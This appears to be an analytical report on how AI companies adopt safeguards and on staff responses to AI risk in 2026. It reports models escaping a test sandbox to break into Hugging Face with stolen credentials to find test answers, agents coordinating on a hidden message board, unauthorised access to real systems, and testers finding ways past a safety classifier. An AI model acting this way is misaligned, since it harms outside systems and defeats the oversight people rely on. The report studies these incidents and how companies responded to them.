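Usage records for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show most clearly how users treat a safeguard that slows them down. At first, the agent asked for approval before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls this a safe default but notes that it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Many users bypassed the checks, as described earlier.

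Many users who kept the checks had weakened them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and that another 43% had rules that were almost as broad, such as permission to run anything written in Python. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. Someone who approves Python to run one harmless script may not realise that a Python program can also delete files.

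Developers could already use a sandbox, a sealed environment that limits what an agent can reach, as a safer way to let it work without constant approval. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as high-maintenance because users have to configure each new ability. It was easier to switch off the approval checks. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes a conflict between engineers who hated "babysitting" the requests and legal and security staff who thought skipping them was too dangerous to allow.

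Anthropic responded with auto mode, which automatically checks the agent's actions. It launched a preview in March 2026, opened the mode to everyone in July, and made it the default in August. In October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other apps. A classifier model reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a mode in which a model reviews the agent's requests.

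In the dangerous-command experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the commands, compared with 13.6% for the paid testers. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, and they stopped six that it had let through. Its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer.

Data from real work support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing less risky work. A model graded the harm, and the figures don't show how common harm was in unflagged sessions. In a separate test with artificial attacks, the safety company Apollo Research found ways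 past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it still missed 7% of the attacks.

Anthropic's earlier safeguard slowed users down hundreds of times a day, and they steadily stopped using it. Anthropic replaced it with auto mode, which appeals to users because it reduces their work and lets them go faster. Business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes than those who didn't, although keen early adopters might have been faster anyway. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the computation that auto mode's classifier uses. But programmers now depend on one company's classifier, so a flaw in it could affect all of them at once.

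### Publishing limitations and test results

Documentation mostly helps people other than the developer who writes it, and much of it is incomplete. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers most often filled in the section on training, and least often the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Developers already know how they trained a model, but finding its limitations takes more testing, and reporting them may put users off.

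Model cards may help the developers who write them more than those developers realise. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation, and found a moderate correlation between adding a card and a rise in weekly downloads. The study is too small to show that the cards caused the rise, but it casts some doubt on the idea that documentation helps only outsiders.

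Frontier AI companies now commonly publish the results of tests they run on models before release, usually in a long document called a system card. The agents built from those models are less well documented. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents, such as test results and known incidents, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Business platforms had the highest share of empty entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Only four agents had their own system card. This omission matters because an agent's risks depend on its tools, memory and permissions as well as on the model.

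| What the developer published | Agents, out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| Compliance with a security or data-protection standard | 25 |
| A general AI safety framework | 15 |
| Scores on tests of ability | 9 |
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 |
| Testing by an outside party | 3 |

Business customers often insist on security certificates before they buy, which would explain the first row. High scores on ability tests attract customers, while safety results may worry them. However, Staufer and colleagues used only public information, and just four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments when asked for corrections. Some of the others may test carefully and publish nothing. HubSpot, for instance, says that an outside firm tried to break into its product, but gives no methods or results.

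Frontier companies aren't clearly becoming more open either. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers, scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall came from the researchers changing some questions and adding less open companies. Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, gave no company more than a C+ on its safety scorecard.

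Even a long disclosure may not let outsiders check a company's conclusion. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about safety that others could verify or prove wrong. Good results on alignment tests are also hard to interpret, because a company's training may simply have taught the model to do well on them.

### Can anyone show that the safeguards work?

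Anthropic has published more of its reasoning about risk than most companies. In October 2025 it released Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for a similar risk from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent security incidents involving its models.

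METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that judgement in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

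METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change. If METR is right, the absence of catastrophes so far is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work, and the safeguards will matter more as models improve. The space shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster were misleading for a similar reason.

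In May 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of AI dangerously speeding up AI research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much better access to the company's data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Developers can't rely on a threshold to trigger a safeguard if informed people disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

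Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, might eventually provide better evidence. Anthropic used it when deciding whether to release Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so researchers suppressed the internal patterns that seemed to represent this suspicion and checked whether it then behaved worse. It behaved somewhat worse in some tests, but the company still judged it safe enough to release. This work is useful, but it requires specialists and access to the model's internals, which most downstream developers don't have. Bengio and colleagues say that current interpretability and verification tools rely on assumptions and are rarely competitive with other methods in practice. Slow adoption of interpretability may be due more to immature methods than to a lack of concern.

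### What voluntary commitments and laws have changed

In May 2024, 16 AI developers promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most capable models. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated such frameworks. Most frameworks contain if-then commitments, such as a promise to add security and monitoring if a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. They focus less on harms that are already common, including fake sexual images of real people. They rarely state the acceptable level of risk as a number, although this is done in aviation and nuclear power.

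It is much harder to observe whether companies follow their frameworks than to count how many have published one. Bengio and colleagues cite an earlier study that found companies had kept their voluntary commitments unevenly. They see a lack of evidence on how far companies keep such commitments, what stops them, and how to get different kinds of developers to adopt safeguards. The frameworks are recent, and no standard outside audit exists.

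Laws now require some of this disclosure. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in 2025 explains how to meet them. More than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta refused. The European Commission could fine these developers only from August 2026. California's frontier AI act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was too early to assess how such laws affect companies' practices or actual harm.

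There are signs that companies may be separating what the law requires from what they promise voluntarily. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for being the first company to write a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. The defence has some merit, because a company that can be fined for breaking any promise in a legal document has a reason to promise less there. But the same incentive means a disclosure law could lead more companies to publish a framework while weakening the promises that can be enforced.

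An older, narrower law has had discouraging results. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and publish a summary. In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tool falls under the law, so the investigators couldn't tell which of the others were breaking it and which were exempt. The EU and California rules are clearer about which companies they cover, and they cover far fewer, which should make them easier to enforce.

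### Comparing the techniques

The ratings of tax and benefit below are judgements, because companies have measured few of these costs in a comparable way.

| Technique | Alignment tax | Visible benefit to the adopter | Default status | Outside requirement | Observed adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference training | Low, sometimes negative | High: people prefer the answers | Built into the main commercial models | None specific | Nearly universal among leading developers |
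| General content filters | Low to moderate | Moderate: fewer embarrassing outputs | Differs by platform | Some customers and laws | Common, but often optional for agent builders |
| Filters for biological and chemical weapons | Moderate, and falling | Low in daily use | On in some leading models | Mostly companies' own frameworks | Several frontier companies |
| Automatic permission checks | Low, may save time | High: fewer interruptions | On for most Claude Code plans | None | Spreading quickly since 2026 |
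| Sandboxes for agents | Moderate: takes work to set up | Moderate: protects the user's own files | Differs by product | Some employers | Documented for 9 of 30 agents |
| Model cards on Hugging Face | Low | Low or uncertain | Optional | Little | Common for popular models, with sections on limits often empty |
| Safety tests of the whole agent | Moderate to high | Low, and results may put customers off | Optional | Limited | Results or cards for few of 30 agents |
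| Interpretability in release decisions | High: needs specialists | Low | Optional | None | Rare |

Techniques with a visible benefit and a low burden on the adopter have generally spread furthest, as Rogers's theory would predict. But eight techniques are too few to separate the causes. Those that help the adopter also tend to add little burden and be on by default, so any one of these features could explain most of the pattern. Vendors also choose what to turn on, and they are more likely to choose safeguards that customers won't mind.

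Developers often leave the limitations section of a model card empty, even though writing a few honest sentences there takes almost no effort compared with training the model. Many users also prefer to switch off a sandbox's checks, although the sandbox protects their own files and passwords. In both cases, people seem to give more weight to a small effort now than to a larger benefit later. This is closer to the intention–behaviour gap than to a conflict between companies and outsiders.

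Filters that stop models from helping people make biological weapons cost money, annoy some legitimate scientists and mainly protect people who aren't customers. Even so, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help beginners make such weapons. Amodei lists Anthropic's biological safeguards among the safety measures that he says were very costly commercially. Mowshowitz accepts that these measures were expensive, but suspects that other legitimate considerations compelled the company to take several of them. Fear of a public disaster, or of being the company that caused one, is also a plausible motive. Even with these other possible motives, the filters are some of the best evidence that concern about a specific, severe risk can change what a company ships.

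Visible incidents have also led companies to accept delays for the sake of safety. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, because someone had misconfigured an outside contractor's test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Cotra writes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. No law required them to do this, and slowing down sets a company back against its competitors. But the incidents had made the harm that safety work is meant to prevent visible to staff, customers and journalists.

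## What happened when AI company staff voiced concern

### Google and Project Maven

The best-known case of AI staff changing their employer's plans took place at Google. In 2017 the company started helping the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Most employees heard about it only in early 2018, and by April more than 3,000 had signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy that Google would never build technology for warfare. About a dozen employees resigned.

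On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google wouldn't renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later the company published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. This was less than staff had asked for in the letter, because Google completed the contract and said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

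The staff had several advantages. More than 1,000 academics signed a letter supporting them, newspapers covered the dispute for weeks, and the contract was small (reportedly about $9 million, though leaked emails discussed much larger sums later). Google also depended on a few thousand AI specialists whom any rival would have hired. Still, Gizmodo reported that Greene described the backlash as terrible for the company, unusually direct evidence that the protest influenced the decision.

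Project Maven continued because other contractors, including Palantir, took over the work, much as the replaceability argument predicts. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons promise from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. That December the Defense Department launched an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model on it.

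A similar protest at Microsoft failed. In February 2019, employees asked the company to cancel a $479 million contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused, saying that Microsoft wouldn't withhold technology from institutions elected in democracies.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI changed its engineering after an incident rather than a protest. Two of its models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were taking a test of hacking ability in a sealed environment. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how they escaped through a previously unknown flaw, reached the open internet, and used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in search of the test answers. Hugging Face found and contained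 the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own models. OpenAI staff later said that the company's agents had been working together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that no employee knew about.

OpenAI first responded by stopping its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let jobs resume one at a time. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.

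Some of the changes should outlast the pause. OpenAI's earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. The new system covers all such runs for models at least as capable as Sol, and it uses roughly a fifth as much computation as the work it monitors. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is the company's own account, but it is specific and dated, and the changes it describes cost money.

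The breach doesn't explain all of this. On August 7 OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which abilities require which safeguards. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the framework committed the company to pausing development at that level. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although its own post lists the breach first among the developments that made the work urgent. The breach almost certainly caused the restrictions on code and internet access, which came immediately after it and before the finding about Astra. The finding could explain much of what followed.

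If it does, some of the credit belongs to people who were worried years earlier. Most of the framework dates from 2023, when no model was near its highest thresholds, and a rule written then is harder to dismiss as one employee's nerves before a launch. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework because its models are reaching those thresholds. The old rules may be out of date, though a company could also rewrite a rule because following it has become a burden. Outsiders will have to compare the two versions to find out.

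OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 16 days after describing the pause. On September 25 it paused training of its latest models again, hours after disclosing that its agents had done things nobody asked for while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one case agents took public information from the financial regulator's site and posted it elsewhere online. The incidents happened in the summer, so they don't show that the August safeguards had failed. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future.

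### "Pacing the Frontier"

In the July statement, published a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* gives competition as the reason for asking a government, since each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. These employees work in the situation that the two-company payoff table describes.

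The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so junior researchers who signed weren't defying their bosses, unlike Google's staff in 2018. The statement also didn't call for any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, went a little further, writing beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

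The government mostly declined. In September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and President Trump said there would be no "putting on brakes". Trump did agree with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. That overlaps with what the staff had requested, but Trump and Xi had many other reasons to discuss AI.

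The companies did more, mainly by publishing information. In September Anthropic released three kinds of figures about its own work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes these as how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also planned to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

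The competition that the statement had complained about soon limited what evaluators could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could speed up other AI developers. That is a respectable safety reason as well as a commercial one, and readers can't tell how much each contributed. The redactions also prevent rivals who might agree to slow down together from checking much of the evidence about each other.

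In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, as a measure that companies could share. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. More capable models tend to score lower. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as a first step. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he admits that this gives competitors a clearer picture of the company, but considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify it.

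On November 30, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that frontier companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. A company would have to show that its safeguards work before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

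Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity is measured after a model has learned to predict text but before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve science problems, so it misses much of what makes the model capable. Kaplan also thinks it would be easy to game. A company that had reached the limit could leave the first stage unchanged and spend the money on more reinforcement learning, which would make the model more capable without changing its score. Companies would also first have to agree on which text to test and how to divide it into pieces, because perplexity depends on both.

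Four months after the statement, two rivals had exchanged data that companies normally keep secret, but neither had yet accepted a shared limit. The statement may have helped, since Pachocki and Kaplan both signed it. But they are senior enough to have published the data without the statement, and the summer's incidents had given both companies a reason to look careful.

### A resignation from Anthropic

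Jacob Coxon's criticism was much harsher and was aimed at the companies themselves. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8, having previously worked at OpenAI, and said he did not want to contribute to a race to build systems that might be impossible to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in the widely read post announcing his decision.

Some current and former AI lab researchers agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Common Dreams adds that Hubinger considers the risk from present models low. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, called the current pace frightening and said that no single company or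 country could solve the problem. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed with Coxon and said that researchers commonly feared that their own work might wipe out humanity.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable. The resignation may have affected the essay's date more than its content. Amodei had already signed the July statement, and a 3,800-word essay with a plan for regulation could have been in preparation well before Coxon left. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes a change of mind over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

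Amodei also had a commercial interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may lose less from a slowdown than companies trying to catch up. Even supposing the concern is sincere, Karpf doesn't want the industry to police itself. But Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay, and OpenAI at least was behind Anthropic by Karpf's account, so commercial advantage can't fully explain the support for it.

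### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

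The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know, and the company might care about the rule, the embarrassment or both. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the policy and the messages, and to know whether OpenAI also fires people for similar breaches unrelated to safety. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, colleagues who can't check it may decide to tell evaluators less. Ethics staff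 at other companies had already said that raising concerns could hurt their careers, but mostly through missed promotions.

### Do incidents change more than statements?

Incidents seem to change engineering more often than public appeals by staff do. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face breach and again after the incidents on government websites, and Anthropic slowed some of its reinforcement learning after its own models broke into real systems. Of the four appeals described here, only the Maven letter visibly changed what a company built. The Microsoft petition failed, and no engineering change can be traced to the July statement or Coxon's resignation.

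These seven cases don't show decisively that incidents work better than appeals, even though all three incidents succeeded and only one of the four appeals did. If the two were equally effective and the four successes fell among the seven cases at random, all three incidents would still succeed about 11% of the time. The cases also aren't independent, since most happened within three months at two companies that watch each other closely. They aren't a random sample either, because outsiders don't hear about an engineer who quietly persuades a manager to drop a project, or about an incident that a company ignores or fixes without telling anyone.

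The appeals also asked for different things. Google's staff wanted their employer to give up one contract, which Pichai had the power to do. The July statement asked a government for tools that don't exist yet, so it would be unfair to call it a failure because no company paused. In the password experiments, too, developers responded to a request for one specific thing they could do.

There are still good reasons to expect incidents to have more influence. An engineer who learns that a model got out through a particular flaw knows what to fix and doesn't have to persuade anyone that it could happen. The company also bears some of the harm, through angry customers, police reports and questions from lawmakers. How companies respond to incidents is therefore a poor guide to how they would treat a risk that hasn't yet embarrassed them. Waiting for incidents is also a bad policy for any risk whose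 first serious incident could be a catastrophe.

How long a change lasts also matters. OpenAI's first pause in training lasted two weeks for the models it was about to release, while the policy Google's staff won lasted almost seven years. The monitoring OpenAI introduced in August may prove more important than either pause, if the company keeps paying for it.

### A promise to stop if enough others do

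In May 2026 an online proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, suggested a pledge for researchers who are afraid of stopping alone. Signers would agree to stop working on more capable models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier AI company also signed. The proposal doesn't specify *K* or *N*. To stop, signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

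A website would verify that signers work at these companies, keep their names secret unless the pledge takes effect, and publish running totals for each company without naming it. Before this, researchers would say in a survey which version of the pledge, if any, they would sign. The idea comes partly from biologists who agreed to halt work on "mirror life", organisms made of mirror-image molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

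The pledge addresses a weakness of resigning, which is that someone who resigns alone loses their job and may change nothing. Someone who signs gives up almost nothing unless enough colleagues join in. Signers also promise to do a specific thing in specific circumstances, so the number of signatures should predict behaviour better than a survey about extinction does. But nothing would force them to keep the promise. Once the stoppage began, each might be tempted to go back to work while the others stayed out, although having their names published would make that embarrassing.

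Getting enough signatures at all seven companies the proposal lists (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek) would be hard. If each company independently had a 90% chance of getting enough, all seven would succeed only about 48% of the time. At 70% each, the chance falls to about 8%. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise the 48% chance to 59%, but some Western researchers might then refuse to sign for fear of handing China the lead.

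Keeping signatories' names secret may be harder still. According to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address, and an employer that found out who had signed could fire them before the pledge took effect. Researchers in the US on H-1B visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs, and researchers in China might face worse than dismissal.

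Another objection, from a commenter on the proposal, was that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The proposal's author replied that the companies still need their researchers, but conceded that a walkout may soon no longer have a major effect. According to Nolan, Anthropic reported in June that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase. A walkout might now slow the company less than it would have a few years ago, and might encourage it to automate the rest of the work.

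According to the proposal, even a pledge that never took effect would be useful, because it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and that the industry can't be left to regulate itself. That inference is shaky, because few signatures could mean either that researchers aren't willing to stop or that they don't trust the website.

### Leaving or staying

Amodei gives the usual case for working on AI despite the danger. If careful people refuse to build it, the world loses cures for diseases and other benefits, or authoritarian governments end up in control of the technology. A company that builds carefully and still makes money can also push its rivals to compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Individual researchers can add that someone has to do the alignment work, and that much of it requires access to the most capable models. OpenAI, for example, now monitors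 activity inside its models while they run, which nobody outside the company could have arranged.

Coxon argues that this reasoning helps to drive the race. In *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, Chivers (2026) summarises his complaint that Anthropic believes it is the only responsible AI company and is therefore racing to get there first. If staff at two companies each believe this about their own employer, both groups will hurry and feel that they are acting out of concern. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who left Google DeepMind after seven years, also turned down offers from other AI companies because he objected to how much power they were accumulating. Arguing that one company is more careful than the others does not answer that objection.

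Critics also doubt that concerned staff control what their companies do politically. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the big issue is the lack of a policy on serious AI incidents, and that he would prefer to have one. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for reporting such incidents publicly.

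Staying may also mislead the public. The pledge proposal suggests that people see researchers going to work and conclude that the danger can't be very serious. Coxon's resignation helped correct that impression, partly because of people who hadn't resigned. A departing employee is easy to dismiss as bitter or badly informed, but it was harder to dismiss Hubinger, who still had the job of making Anthropic's models safe and said publicly that nobody there yet knew how to do that for a superintelligence.
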